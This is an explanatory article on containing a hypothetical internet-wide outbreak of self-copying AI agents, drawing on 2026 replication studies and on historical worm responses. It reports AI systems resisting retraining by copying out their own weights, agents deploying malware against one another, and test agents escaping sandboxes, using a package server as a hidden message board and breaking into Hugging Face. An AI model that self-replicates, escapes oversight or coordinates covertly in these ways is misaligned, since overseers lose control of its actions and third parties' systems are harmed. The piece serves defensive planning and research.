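# Coordinated shutdown and recovery plans for an internet-wide AI agent outbreak

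## What an AI agent outbreak would be and what it needs to keep running

An AI agent outbreak is the spread of self-copying AI agents across machines owned by many organisations, none of which could stop it alone. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can carry out many steps without a person directing each one. Most agents write software or do office work. The agents in an outbreak would also break into other machines and install working copies of themselves, which would then do the same. Governments, AI companies, network operators and ordinary organisations would have to act together to stop them, since each controls only part of what the agents depend on.

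The closest precedent for an AI agent outbreak is the worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. In 2017, the WannaCry worm used a single flaw to disrupt critical infrastructure in 150 countries, according to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a June 2026 University of Toronto study by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues. A worm like WannaCry carries one method of entry, which its author wrote in advance, so repairing the flaw protects a machine from it. An agent can examine each machine it reaches, find that machine's flaws, and write an attack to fit, so no single repair keeps it out. This takes a lot of computing. The agents in the Toronto study made hundreds of calls to a language model for every machine they attacked. Like a conventional worm, an agent needs machines it can reach and enter, but it also needs continued access to a model, which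 has to run on somebody's hardware. Much of what defenders could do in an outbreak involves finding that hardware and turning it off.

Security teams usually divide their response to an intrusion into stages. Detection means noticing that something is wrong and working out what it is. Containment means stopping further spread and harm, even if infected machines remain. Eradication means removing every copy of the agents and every means of access they left behind, such as a stolen password that still works. Recovery means returning systems to service in a state that people can trust, ideally from a known-good baseline, which is a saved copy of the software, settings, credentials, data or model that the team has good reason to think the intruder never touched.

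Inside one company, these stages happen in roughly that order. In an outbreak, different organisations would be at different stages on the same day, and one that had finished could have to start again because of reinfection, the infection of a machine it had already cleaned. The time available to act depends on the doubling time, which is how long the number of infected machines takes to double early in an outbreak. In one day, 100 infected machines become 1,600 if the doubling time is six hours, but about 126 if it is three days.

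### Where the reasoning happens and who can switch it off

The part of an agent that sits on an infected machine may be very small. Some agents use a hosted model, which a provider runs in its own data centre and customers' software reaches over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The infected machine then holds only a key that identifies a paying account and a harness, the program that sends the model its instructions, runs the commands that come back and reports the results. The provider can cancel the key, close the account or, at the extreme, withdraw the model from everybody. Nolan notes in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026) that the largest models have to run in data centres, which makes it easier for their developers to monitor them and shut them down.

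This kind of cut-off leaves the infection, the stolen passwords and the back doors in place, but nothing directs the infected machines any more. It has two obvious weak points. If the agents use keys stolen from real customers, the provider has to cut off innocent businesses. And if the harness works with several providers' models, the agents can switch to another provider when one cuts them off, so the providers have to act at about the same time.

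An open-weight model is a model whose files anyone can download and run, so no provider can switch it off. Agents built on one need graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run language models at a useful speed, and can rent or steal them. A cloud company can end a rental if it knows which customer to look at. Renting is cheap. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group Palisade, puts the price at $5–8 an hour for the largest open-weight model it tested and $1–2 an hour for the smaller ones. If the agents steal GPUs, the people who can shut them down are the owner of each captured machine, who may not know about the intruder, and whoever runs the network that connects it.

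Taking the model's files off the internet would do little to stop an open-weight outbreak already under way. In most of the successful runs that Air and colleagues recorded, the agent copied the files from the machine it was already on. In a smaller number, it downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, though nobody had suggested this.

In the Toronto design, an infected machine doesn't need its own GPU, because its agent can send its reasoning work to an infected machine that has one. The GPU machines are therefore the ones to find first, since there are far fewer of them (5 of the 33 machines on the Toronto test network). But when one goes down, the machines that relied on it switch to another, and surviving copies can re-enter machines that defenders have cleaned. Turning off half the GPUs would slow such an outbreak, but stopping it would require turning off nearly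 all of them.

Mixed outbreaks use both open-weight models and models that run only through their makers' services. The Palisade tests of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models show how one could start. Those models could not copy their own files, so they broke into the target machine over the API and installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead. If Anthropic or OpenAI had then closed the account, the original attacker would have stopped, but the installed copy would have kept running. That copy would have been a much weaker attacker. Against the same target, Claude Opus 4.6 left a working copy in 81% of runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 19%. It is therefore worth cutting off the provider's model early to slow the spread, though somebody still has to clear the machines one by one. A mixed outbreak can also run its strong model on a private server that directs weaker machines elsewhere,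 in which case the company hosting that server can shut the strong model off.

### Agents that people release and agents that act on their own

A person might release self-copying agents on purpose, as criminals and states already do with ordinary malware. Agents started for another purpose might also begin copying themselves without being asked. The two cases would look much alike on the network, and the first steps of containment would be the same.

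The difference between released agents and agents acting on their own shows up later. Released agents have an operator, whom the police can look for and who can send out an improved version once defenders find something that works. Agents acting on their own have no operator to arrest or negotiate with, but the company or customer that started them probably has the logs, the original instructions and the model's name, which would save investigators a great deal of time.

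In all the 2026 tests of spread described below, researchers told the agents to spread, so the results measure whether agents can do it, not whether they would choose to. Air and colleagues collect earlier findings on whether they would. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its own files in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when their task came under operational pressure. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations by the end of 2025, although the measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

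In a case from August 2026, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, the job of rewriting one shared program in a different programming language. The goals conflicted, and the agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. The researchers created the conflict deliberately, so the test doesn't show how often this would happen in normal use. But it is evidence that self-copying code can appear without anyone asking for it.

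A hosted model acting on its own would also have to get its own files out of the company that runs it and find enough hardware for them. Alternatively, it could install an open-weight model, as Claude and GPT did in the Palisade tests. Anthropic and OpenAI now give autonomous replication less attention in their release rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once listed it among the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version drops it. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up a release.

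### What the 2026 tests found

By 2025 a model could copy itself onto a machine that someone had opened to it. Pan and colleagues (2025) gave the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B direct access to the target machine, and it succeeded in 70% of attempts, as Air and colleagues report. RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tests the steps of self-replication with 86 tasks, which cover obtaining resources, copying out model files, installing them on new hardware and staying there. The five leading models tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but they could do many of the steps and were improving quickly. RepliBench scored the steps separately, and nobody had yet shown a model breaking into a machine and then copying itself there.

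The Palisade study of May 2026 combined the two steps. Each run had one machine for the agent and one target, which hosted a web application with a single easy flaw. The agent got one prompt to break in, find login details, and install a complete copy of the model and its harness on the target. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The table gives results against the first target. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, treats refusals as failures.

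| Model | How the agent ran | Working copies / runs without a refusal | Success rate | Rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | open-weight | 9 / 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | open-weight | 0 / 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | open-weight | 4 / 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open-weight | 16 / 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | hosted | 2 / 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | hosted | 6 / 37 | 16% | 14% |
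| Claude Opus 4.6 | hosted | 29 / 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | hosted | 0 / 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | hosted | 0 / 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | hosted | 12 / 36 | 33% | 15% |

Which of the two rates to use depends on who controls the model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can train it not to refuse, so it is fair to leave refusals out of the rate. With a hosted model, refusals are part of the provider's defence, so the lower rate, which includes them, seems the better guide, at least until an attacker finds a wording that avoids refusals.

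When the Claude models failed to produce a working copy, they had usually already broken into the target. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies, because it failed at moving the files and getting the model to run. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, had mostly overcome these problems. Companies have released stronger models since, so these rates probably understate what agents can do now.

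Air and colleagues also tested whether an agent could copy itself along a chain of machines. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with one prompt, and with no further help it copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India, entering each machine through a different flaw. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes. At each step the agent had exactly one target, whose address it already had. An outbreak grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before someone removes it, and the experiment did not test this. The targets also had no defensive software and kept their login details where real web applications seldom do. Air and colleagues identify the most likely obstacle outside the laboratory as finding machines with suitable GPUs that an agent can reach from the internet and break into.

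The Toronto study comes closer to an outbreak, because its agents had to find their own targets and could branch. Guan and colleagues built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, a mix of servers, workstations and small connected devices, and released one agent that had no prior knowledge of the network. They did 15 runs of seven days each. All the runs used the same unaltered open-weight model from 2025, which was small enough to run on one GPU.

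Over the 15 runs, the agents made 954 attempts on machines. They identified the right weakness in 785, gained administrator control in 346, and started an independent copy in 306, an average of 20.4 machines per run. About two in three attempts failed, but this mattered little because other copies returned to the difficult machines and tried again. In one representative run, the agents took 27 machines over five generations of copying. When given a published description of a weakness that became public only after the model's training ended, the agents took control in 41 of 67 attempts, so defenders cannot count on having weeks to install a repair.

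The agents are designed to run on stolen processors, but in the 15 main runs their model ran on the researchers' own pool of GPUs. Guan and colleagues say the agents may therefore have spread faster in those runs than an attacker starting from one GPU could achieve. In a separate test of stealing computing power, the agents installed and started the model on a captured GPU machine in 68.8% of 32 attempts.

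The larger doubt is whether the test network resembled a real one. Every machine on it had at least one weakness that the researchers had planted, none ran antivirus or other defensive software, and no internal barriers separated one part of the network from another. A real company's network would mix vulnerable machines with well-kept ones, and someone might be watching it. The figure of 20.4 out of 33 is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of real machines that agents would take over. The study does show that a modest, freely available model can work out a different attack for each of many different machines and keep going for a week. Some conditions favoured the defenders, since the researchers gave the agents no means of hiding and the model was already behind the best open-weight ones. But the researchers had also written special tools for the copying step, without which the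 model kept making errors.

Copying speed varied widely between tests. A single copy took 30 to 60 minutes in the Palisade runs. In Toronto, the agents took about five days to reach half the network, an average of one doubling about every thirty hours, though the growth looked closer to linear than exponential. The difference must be partly because the Palisade agents had the target's address and one simple flaw to find. Nobody has measured a doubling time on anything like the real internet.

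Household devices are the subject of Anthropic's warning of 12 October 2026. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, argue that small models may be months away from copying themselves across things like smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. Such an outbreak would have no central point to shut off, though it might double only every few days. They report three experiments:

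- A model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware.
- A 26-billion-parameter model ran across 15 TV boxes, at about $55 each, and produced 0.39 tokens a second. Tokens are the word fragments in which a model writes, and at that speed 100,000 tokens of reasoning would take three days.
- On eight cloud machines imitating Android devices, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed the whole copying cycle and reached all eight in four of five trials. The smaller models tested could do individual steps but could not string them together.

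Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up step rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, which matters for any long outbreak. The forecast of months depends on small models matching GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Anthropic calls this a rough estimate.

Security practitioners soon objected. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had explicit orders to spread, and that the target machines required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) records similar points from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the technology journalist Brandon Vigliarolo.

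The complaint about orders barely applies to an outbreak that somebody releases, since that person would give the same orders. The objection about the missing password is fairer, and Zhou and Freeman treat their result as an upper bound because of it. Still, many devices are badly secured. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that were mostly TV boxes and cheap routers, had more than two million at its peak, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. The article also reports an estimate from the Anthropic researchers that this many devices could run about 133,000 copies of a model at once, with a combined output equal to only about 40 high-end GPUs.

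A more serious limitation is that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server, because the imitation devices were too small to hold it. Anthropic therefore tested a mixed arrangement, with a central server that someone could have switched off. An outbreak without a central server is still a forecast. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives an idea of how far the smallest models still have to go. In it, a 1-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer had three devices to control and tried to switch on a garage light that does not exist.

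No internet-wide AI agent outbreak had occurred by mid-October 2026. "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," the Anthropic researchers wrote, as quoted by Saxton, and the Toronto agents never ran outside their isolated network. OpenAI's agents did break into a real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, but that intrusion had a known source and victim. The only real cases that show how something spreads across the whole internet, and what it takes to stop it, are the worms that people wrote before language models existed.

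## How past internet-wide worms were stopped

Five worms released between 1988 and 2017 each drew a different response. None could devise a new attack on its own, although Conficker's creators kept rewriting it to evade the people trying to stop it.

### The Morris worm, 1988

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the first internet-wide worm on the evening of 2 November 1988. The internet then had perhaps 60,000 computers, most of them at universities, research laboratories and military sites. The worm got in through flaws in two common programs, one for email and one for looking up users, and by guessing weak passwords. Morris wanted it to spread unnoticed, so each new copy checked whether the machine already had one. But he worried that people would fake the answer to keep the worm out, so he made about one copy in seven stay regardless. This was so many that machines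 filled up with copies and slowed severely within hours, which is how their owners found out. The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines comes from a guess that the worm reached a tenth of the network.

Programmers at Berkeley and MIT analyzed the worm overnight, and Berkeley was sending out fixes by early morning. By then many sites had disconnected from the network or turned off their mail programs. This kept the worm from getting in or out, but it also blocked the fixes and instructions, which were being sent by email over the same network. A friend of Morris's at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. According to the appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction in 1991, the message got through too late to help because the network route was clogged.

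The 1988 worm was mostly gone within a few days and did no deliberate damage. The response worked largely because the right programmers already knew one another, but sites outside their circle had no obvious person to call. Within weeks DARPA, the US defence research agency that had funded the early internet, set up a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. The team gave people a permanent place to report problems and could put them in touch with someone able to solve them. An organisation that disconnects during an AI agent outbreak would also have nobody to turn to, unless it had arranged another way to get instructions.

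### Code Red and Slammer

Code Red appeared in July 2001 and attacked Microsoft's web server software through a flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch about a month earlier. Each infected machine picked internet addresses at random and tried to infect whatever it found there. On 19 July the worm infected more than 359,000 machines, and in the early stages the number doubled about every 37 minutes. Moore, Shannon and Brown reported these measurements in a 2002 study, and *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) compares them with those of Slammer, the worm that followed.

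A worm that scans at random grows along an S-shaped curve. If *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that already have the worm, and *K* is the rate at which one copy infects new machines at the start, then *a* grows at a rate of *K* × *a* × (1 − *a*). Early on, (1 − *a*) is close to 1, so the number of infected machines doubles at regular intervals. Later, most attempts land on machines that already have the worm, and growth slows. If the number doubled every 37 minutes, a single infected machine would become 359,000 in a little over 11 hours.

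Nobody stopped Code Red before the 19th of the month, when it was programmed to stop spreading and make the infected machines attack the White House website. The worm targeted the site's numerical address instead of its name, so technicians could avoid the attack by moving the site to another address. Code Red began spreading again on 1 August, by which time Microsoft and the US government were urging owners to install the patch. Restarting a machine removed the worm from its memory, but an unpatched machine could be infected again, and neglected servers kept spreading the worm for months.

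Slammer, also called Sapphire, spread too fast for people to respond. It started just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003 and reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Moore and colleagues measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, plus or minus one second, during the first minute. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, but this is a minimum because their monitors could not detect every copy.

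Slammer spread so fast because of the way it scanned. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply. Slammer fitted into one 404-byte packet, the unit in which networks carry data, and a flaw in Microsoft's database software let that one packet infect a machine. An infected machine could send out copies without waiting for replies, as fast as its connection allowed, which averaged about 4,000 a second. After three minutes the infected machines were together trying 55 million addresses a second, using up so much network capacity that the worm's growth was slowing.

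Slammer carried no instructions to harm anything, so this traffic did all the damage. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), the journal version of the same work, mentions failures at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, and in part of Bank of America's cash machine network. Many sites lost their connection because a few infected machines on their own networks had filled it with traffic.

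Within an hour, many network operators were blocking all traffic to port 1434, the numbered channel that Slammer used. That relieved the networks but did nothing to limit the worm's spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. The block caused unusually little disruption, because hardly anything important used port 1434. Moore and colleagues point out that if Slammer had used the port for ordinary web pages, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm. To remove the worm, owners had to restart their machines and install a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier.

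Slammer's author made two errors in the code that chose target addresses, so any one copy could reach only some of the internet. This protected hardly anyone, because the copies started from different points and together covered nearly everything. The errors mainly made the infected machines harder to count. A more careful author could have done much more harm. If the worm had gone dormant after ten minutes, it would have remained on more than 75,000 machines, and defenders might have needed hours or days just to identify the attack.

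Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms had to be automatic because no administrator could react in time. On present evidence, this argument is weaker for AI agents. The Toronto agents' average doubling time was about thirty hours, roughly 50 times as long as Code Red's and more than 10,000 times as long as Slammer's. People would probably have time to act, but no comparable flood of traffic would alert them.

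*Handling Pandemic-Scale Cyber Threats* (Shostack and Dykstra, 2024) notes that neither worm forced a large group of people to change their habits for long. It compares both to forest fires or floods, which can be terrible but which emergency services know how to handle. Owners only had to install one patch, but they would have to keep defending their machines against an attacker that looks for another way in.

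### Conficker, from 2008

Conficker began spreading on 20 November 2008, through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier. The patch worked, but the security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009. By late December the worm had infected between 1 and 1.5 million machines. The fullest account of the response is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a "Lessons Learned" report commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security and based on interviews with 15 of those involved.

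Whoever wrote Conficker wanted to be able to send new instructions to the infected machines later. Defenders could easily have shut down a fixed web address, so each machine instead used the date to calculate a new list of 250 random-looking domain names each day, with endings such as .com and .org, and tried them all. The person or group behind the worm could run the same calculation, register just one of the names, and put an update there for the machines to collect.

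Researchers soon worked out the calculation and could produce each day's list in advance. If they registered every name first, the worm's author would have nowhere to put an update. They pointed the names at sinkholes, servers that record which machines connect to them. This cut off the author and gave the defenders a rough count of the infected machines. The defenders could not use the names to send a command to remove the worm, because the infected machines accepted only programs carrying the author's cryptographic signature.

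The method had already failed once for lack of money. In late 2008 the security firm FireEye used it against Srizbi, a large botnet (a network of infected machines under one controller), and kept the controllers out for about two weeks, until it could no longer pay for the names. The Conficker effort nearly failed for the same reason. In January 2009 a small company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 names a day at its own expense, and it asked for help from ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's naming system. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) records the view at the time that the arrangement was unsustainable and put a precarious burden on one person.

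Sustaining the effort against the Conficker worm depended on the registries, the organisations that keep the master list of domain names under each ending. Three companies, VeriSign, Afilias and Neustar, ran the .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz lists. On 3 February 2009 they met ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI and several researchers in Atlanta and agreed to block the worm's domain names directly. ICANN waived its fees. China's registry agreed to block names ending in .cn, more readily than the others had expected. When the Conficker Working Group announced itself on 12 February, it had already secured every name on the worm's lists for the next ten days.

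The group had to block names carefully because the randomly generated ones sometimes belonged to somebody. The calculation for 13 March produced an address owned by Southwest Airlines, and millions of infected machines could have overwhelmed the airline's website if the airline had not redirected the traffic to a sinkhole. The group occasionally shut down a legitimate site by mistake and gave it back soon after the owner complained. Few people objected to the group taking names away, although no law or regulator had given it that power.

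### How Conficker's author answered

Four days after the announcement, a new version of the worm appeared that could receive updates without contacting a domain. In late February, researchers found a much larger rewrite, usually called Conficker C. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day instead of 250, under the endings of more than 100 countries. Infected machines could also pass updates directly to one another.

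The group had about three weeks to bring in the country registries. ICANN had never tried to reach them all in an emergency, and some of its contact details were out of date. Most registries cooperated, but some needed a court order before they would block a name. Piscitello observes that because there was a new list every day, even one day's delay could hold up the response. More broadly, he argues that blocking does not scale. The worm's author could lengthen the list with a small change to the program, while the defenders had to find more people, and each extra registry was another chance for a mistake.

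In March the group failed to block two or three domain names (The Rendon Group gives both numbers), and the worm's author used them to move machines from an older version to Conficker C. In all, nearly a million machines changed over. The group missed the names mostly because of human error in preparing the lists, which people with other jobs did on nights and weekends.

The jump to 50,000 names was less dangerous than it looked, though. Each machine with Conficker C tried only 500 of the names on any day, so if defenders had failed to block one name, the attackers could have reached about 1% of those machines. The older versions tried all 250 of their names, so one unblocked name could have let the attackers reach every machine running them. That supports the many members who thought containing the older versions mattered more. It also fits the suspicion of some members that the long list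 was a decoy to exhaust them while the real updates passed from machine to machine.

The group had blocked the domain names, and nothing happened on 1 April despite weeks of alarm in the press. A week later, the author used the machine-to-machine route to install a spam program and fake antivirus software on machines with Conficker C. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought the fake software, at $50–100 each, and that the FBI and foreign police arrested several people connected with it in 2011. The Rendon Group knew of no further action by the author. Blocking domains had failed to contain Conficker C, but the older versions, which were on far more machines, stayed cut off from the author.

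### What the working group counted as success and failure

Nearly everyone The Rendon Group interviewed thought the defenders' group had succeeded in its main aim of keeping the worm's author from controlling the infected machines. They gave much of the credit to ICANN and the country registries. But these were members judging their own work, and the report also offers another explanation, which is that the author doesn't seem to have tried very hard. Interviewees thought a determined author would have found a gap, since the defenders had to be nearly perfect every day. The publicity may have frightened the author off, or the author may have planned all along to rent the machines out for fake antivirus.

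Members had mixed feelings about how the group worked. It ran on consensus and personal trust, which helped competitors cooperate and let it change course quickly. But by late March the mailing list had at least 300 people, too many to make decisions, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. The group split into smaller teams for tasks such as analysing the program, registering names and handling sinkhole data. Leaders could not give orders because, one member said, people would have quit. Several members described burnout, and their most common advice to their earlier selves was to prepare for a longer fight. A few thought that two or three paid staff might have prevented some of the mistakes with the lists, though others said mistakes might have happened anyway.

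The US government played a small part. It had paid for some of the research on the worm, and individual officials followed the mailing lists, but members complained that the government received information and shared none. The national computer emergency team joined the list only in mid-March, after the first slips. Some members wanted more government help, while others thought American leadership would have made it harder to cooperate with other countries.

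The clearest failure was in cleaning infected computers. Members called the cleanup an "absolute failure" and "barely even touched", although one thought it had been impossible from the start. Conficker turned off Windows updates and many antivirus products, so the usual automatic repairs did not reach infected machines. It also spread on USB sticks, which reinfected cleaned computers, including some attached to hospital equipment. The Register (2010) reported that infected companies disappeared from the sinkhole records and reappeared days or weeks later, probably because they had restored from backups that contained the worm.

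Estimates of how many machines stayed infected with Conficker vary, partly because sinkholes count internet addresses, not machines. One machine may use several addresses in a week, and a whole office may share one. A year after the outbreak, estimates for the older versions ranged from 5 to 13 million machines, and in August 2010 the figure was still about six million. Conficker C, by contrast, shrank from over a million addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 by December.

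Asghari and colleagues followed the sinkhole records for almost six years, to September 2014, when nearly a million machines still had the worm. Its author had long since abandoned it, so the records are an unusually clear measure of how fast people remove a worm that nobody is maintaining. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year after its peak, so half were still infected after about eighteen months. The number seemed to fall even more slowly than people were replacing computers that ran Windows XP.

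Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had by then set up national centres that worked with internet providers to warn customers and help them remove infections. Asghari and colleagues found no clear evidence that these countries had better clean-up rates than others. A difference as large as the one they measured would arise by chance about half the time. The German and Dutch centres said they had passed the Conficker data on, so the providers may have decided that a worm with no controller wasn't worth the cost of calling customers. That was probably a mistake, because a machine open to one infection is usually open to others. Up to 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous program, also had Conficker, though the figure is 6% when the records are matched day by day.

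Conficker was still around in 2017, when the security firm Trend Micro counted more than 2.5 million infections, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* (2017). That is more than Asghari and colleagues found three years earlier, probably because Trend Micro counted infections over a year rather than machines infected at one time.

Conficker suggests that defenders can contain a worm for years without eradicating it, as long as the machines still infected depend on something the defenders control. Remaining copies of Conficker's older versions could do little more than spread until they received an update, whereas a remaining copy of an AI agent with access to a model could keep working on its own.

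### WannaCry, 2017

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017, encrypting the files on each machine it reached and demanding payment to unlock them. Within days, Europol, the European police agency, put the number of victims at 200,000. The worm used an attack that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked the month before. Microsoft had released a patch in March for the flaw that the attack exploited, so, as with the three earlier worms, every machine infected through that flaw could in principle have been protected beforehand.

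Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped WannaCry by accident. Each new copy of the worm first tried to reach a web address with a long, meaningless name, and shut down if it got an answer. Nobody owned the name, so the worm kept spreading. Hutchins saw the name in the code and registered it for about $10 to count infected machines, as the Conficker researchers had done. New copies then got an answer and shut down. According to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), this happened seven hours after the attack began.

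Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows for certain why the check was there. A common guess is that it was a clumsy way of avoiding study, since researchers often run suspicious programs on a sealed network that answers every request. The switch did not restore files that the worm had already encrypted, and it worked only on machines that could reach the address. A company that disconnected from the internet, or blocked the strange name as a precaution, therefore lost its protection. Altered copies without the check appeared within days. Microsoft meanwhile issued the patch for old versions of Windows that it no longer supported, which gave their owners a lasting repair.

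Halstead and Righetti put the damage at about $1 billion. They think worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya, a more destructive worm that followed in June, could each have cost about $100 billion after modest changes to the code. These figures are rough, but they give some idea of how much depended on a check that WannaCry did not need.

### What each response relied on

| Worm | A fixed flaw | A central control point | A mistake by the author | Willing volunteers |
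|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | Yes, programmers wrote repairs overnight | None | Too many copies, so owners noticed at once | University programmers |
| Code Red (2001) | Yes, patch a month old | None | A fixed calendar and a fixed target address | Minor part |
| Slammer (2003) | Yes, patch six months old | None | Coding errors, which did little to slow it | Network operators, too late to limit infections |
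| Conficker (from 2008) | Yes, patch four weeks old, but millions of machines never got it | Daily domain names, until machines could update one another | Few, though a start date in the code gave defenders a deadline | Essential |
| WannaCry (2017) | Yes, patch two months old | One domain name, which worked as an off switch | The off switch itself | One researcher |

All five responses relied on the worm exploiting a flaw that stayed the same, and an adaptive agent running on an open-weight model would remove most of that advantage. Each patch would still leave fewer machines for the agent to take over, but none would end the outbreak. Halstead and Righetti argue that worms like WannaCry are rare mainly because few people can find a flaw that opens huge numbers of machines without anyone clicking on anything. The agents in Toronto didn't need such a flaw because they used whatever weakness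 each machine had.

Agents that can plan for themselves don't need orders from a central server, so an outbreak would have a central control point only if the agents' design included one. Defenders can sometimes disrupt a network that has no central control point. On 31 August 2026, the security firm CrowdStrike, the US Justice Department and several partners acted against Sality, a botnet whose machines passed instructions among themselves, according to a Justice Department announcement in Shadowserver Foundation's *Media Coverage*. They used a peer-to-peer sinkhole, which generally means getting infected machines to accept the defenders' computers as members of the network. A similar method might isolate agents that share information or use one another's GPUs, but a copy with its own GPU could keep running alone.

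The agents in the 2026 tests made many mistakes, so mistakes are likely in an outbreak too, but defenders cannot count on one they can exploit. Copies of an agent share a model and usually a harness, so a fault in either could affect all of them at once. Defenders could download the same open-weight model and look for such faults before an outbreak. It is much less certain that they would find a lasting one, because an agent that writes code may be able to repair its own harness.

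Volunteers would still be available, because they are the only item in the table that doesn't depend on how the attacker builds the program. They would have a harder job than the Conficker group, which knew each morning exactly which domain names to block and which registry to ask. In an open-weight outbreak, the nearest equivalent would be a list of the captured machines with GPUs, which defenders would have to find one at a time while the agents looked for more.

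## Recognising an outbreak in time

The number of machines that defenders have to clean depends on how fast the agents spread and how long people take to realise what is happening. The equation for Code Red's growth gives a rough idea of the time available. With *i* for the infected share of vulnerable machines, and *K* counted per day, it reads

*di/dt* = *K* · *i*(1 − *i*)

While *i* is small, the number of infected machines doubles every 0.69/*K* days, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. If each copy takes over one new machine every two days, *K* is 0.5 and the number doubles about every 33 hours.

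Growth from 100 infected machines to 10 million is a 100,000-fold increase, which takes about 16.6 doublings. How long that lasts depends entirely on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time from 100 to 10 million machines |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds | Slammer | under 3 minutes |
| 37 minutes | Code Red | about 10 hours |
| 1.6 days | average over the Toronto tests | about 27 days |

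The calculation assumes far more than 10 million vulnerable machines. If there were only 20 million, the factor (1 − *i*) would slow the later growth and add about one more doubling. Slammer and Code Red ran out of vulnerable machines long before 10 million, so their rows show only how fast they were spreading.

The Toronto figure is very rough. One copy became 20.4 on average in seven days, a doubling time of 1.6 days. But the test network had only 33 machines, and the agents held more than half of them by the end of the week, so they were running short of targets. Fitting the equation to the same start and finish corrects for this and gives a doubling time of about 30 hours, which would shorten the 27 days to about three weeks. This estimate still assumes the curve has the right shape, which is doubtful because growth in the tests was nearly linear.

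Much of that time would pass before the outbreak looked large. Growing from 100 machines to 10,000 takes 6.6 doublings, or eight to eleven days at the Toronto speeds. Ten thousand hijacked machines would be hard to notice because criminals already run networks of millions. Each day of delay at this stage would leave defenders with roughly 55–75% more machines to clean.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face intrusion

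In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. This was not an outbreak, because OpenAI had started the agents and could stop them by ending its tests. But the two companies' accounts record in unusual detail how long people took to recognise that AI agents were acting on their own in somebody else's systems.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no direct internet access. But they could fetch software from an internal package server, and they found ways to use the server for other things.

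The first signs came during training, weeks before the intrusion. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file for its task asked for it in a note on the package server, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Other agents found the note and added their own, so the server became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. On 26 May some agents used the server to reach the internet. Around that time an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed the forbidden internet access, but nobody started a wider response.

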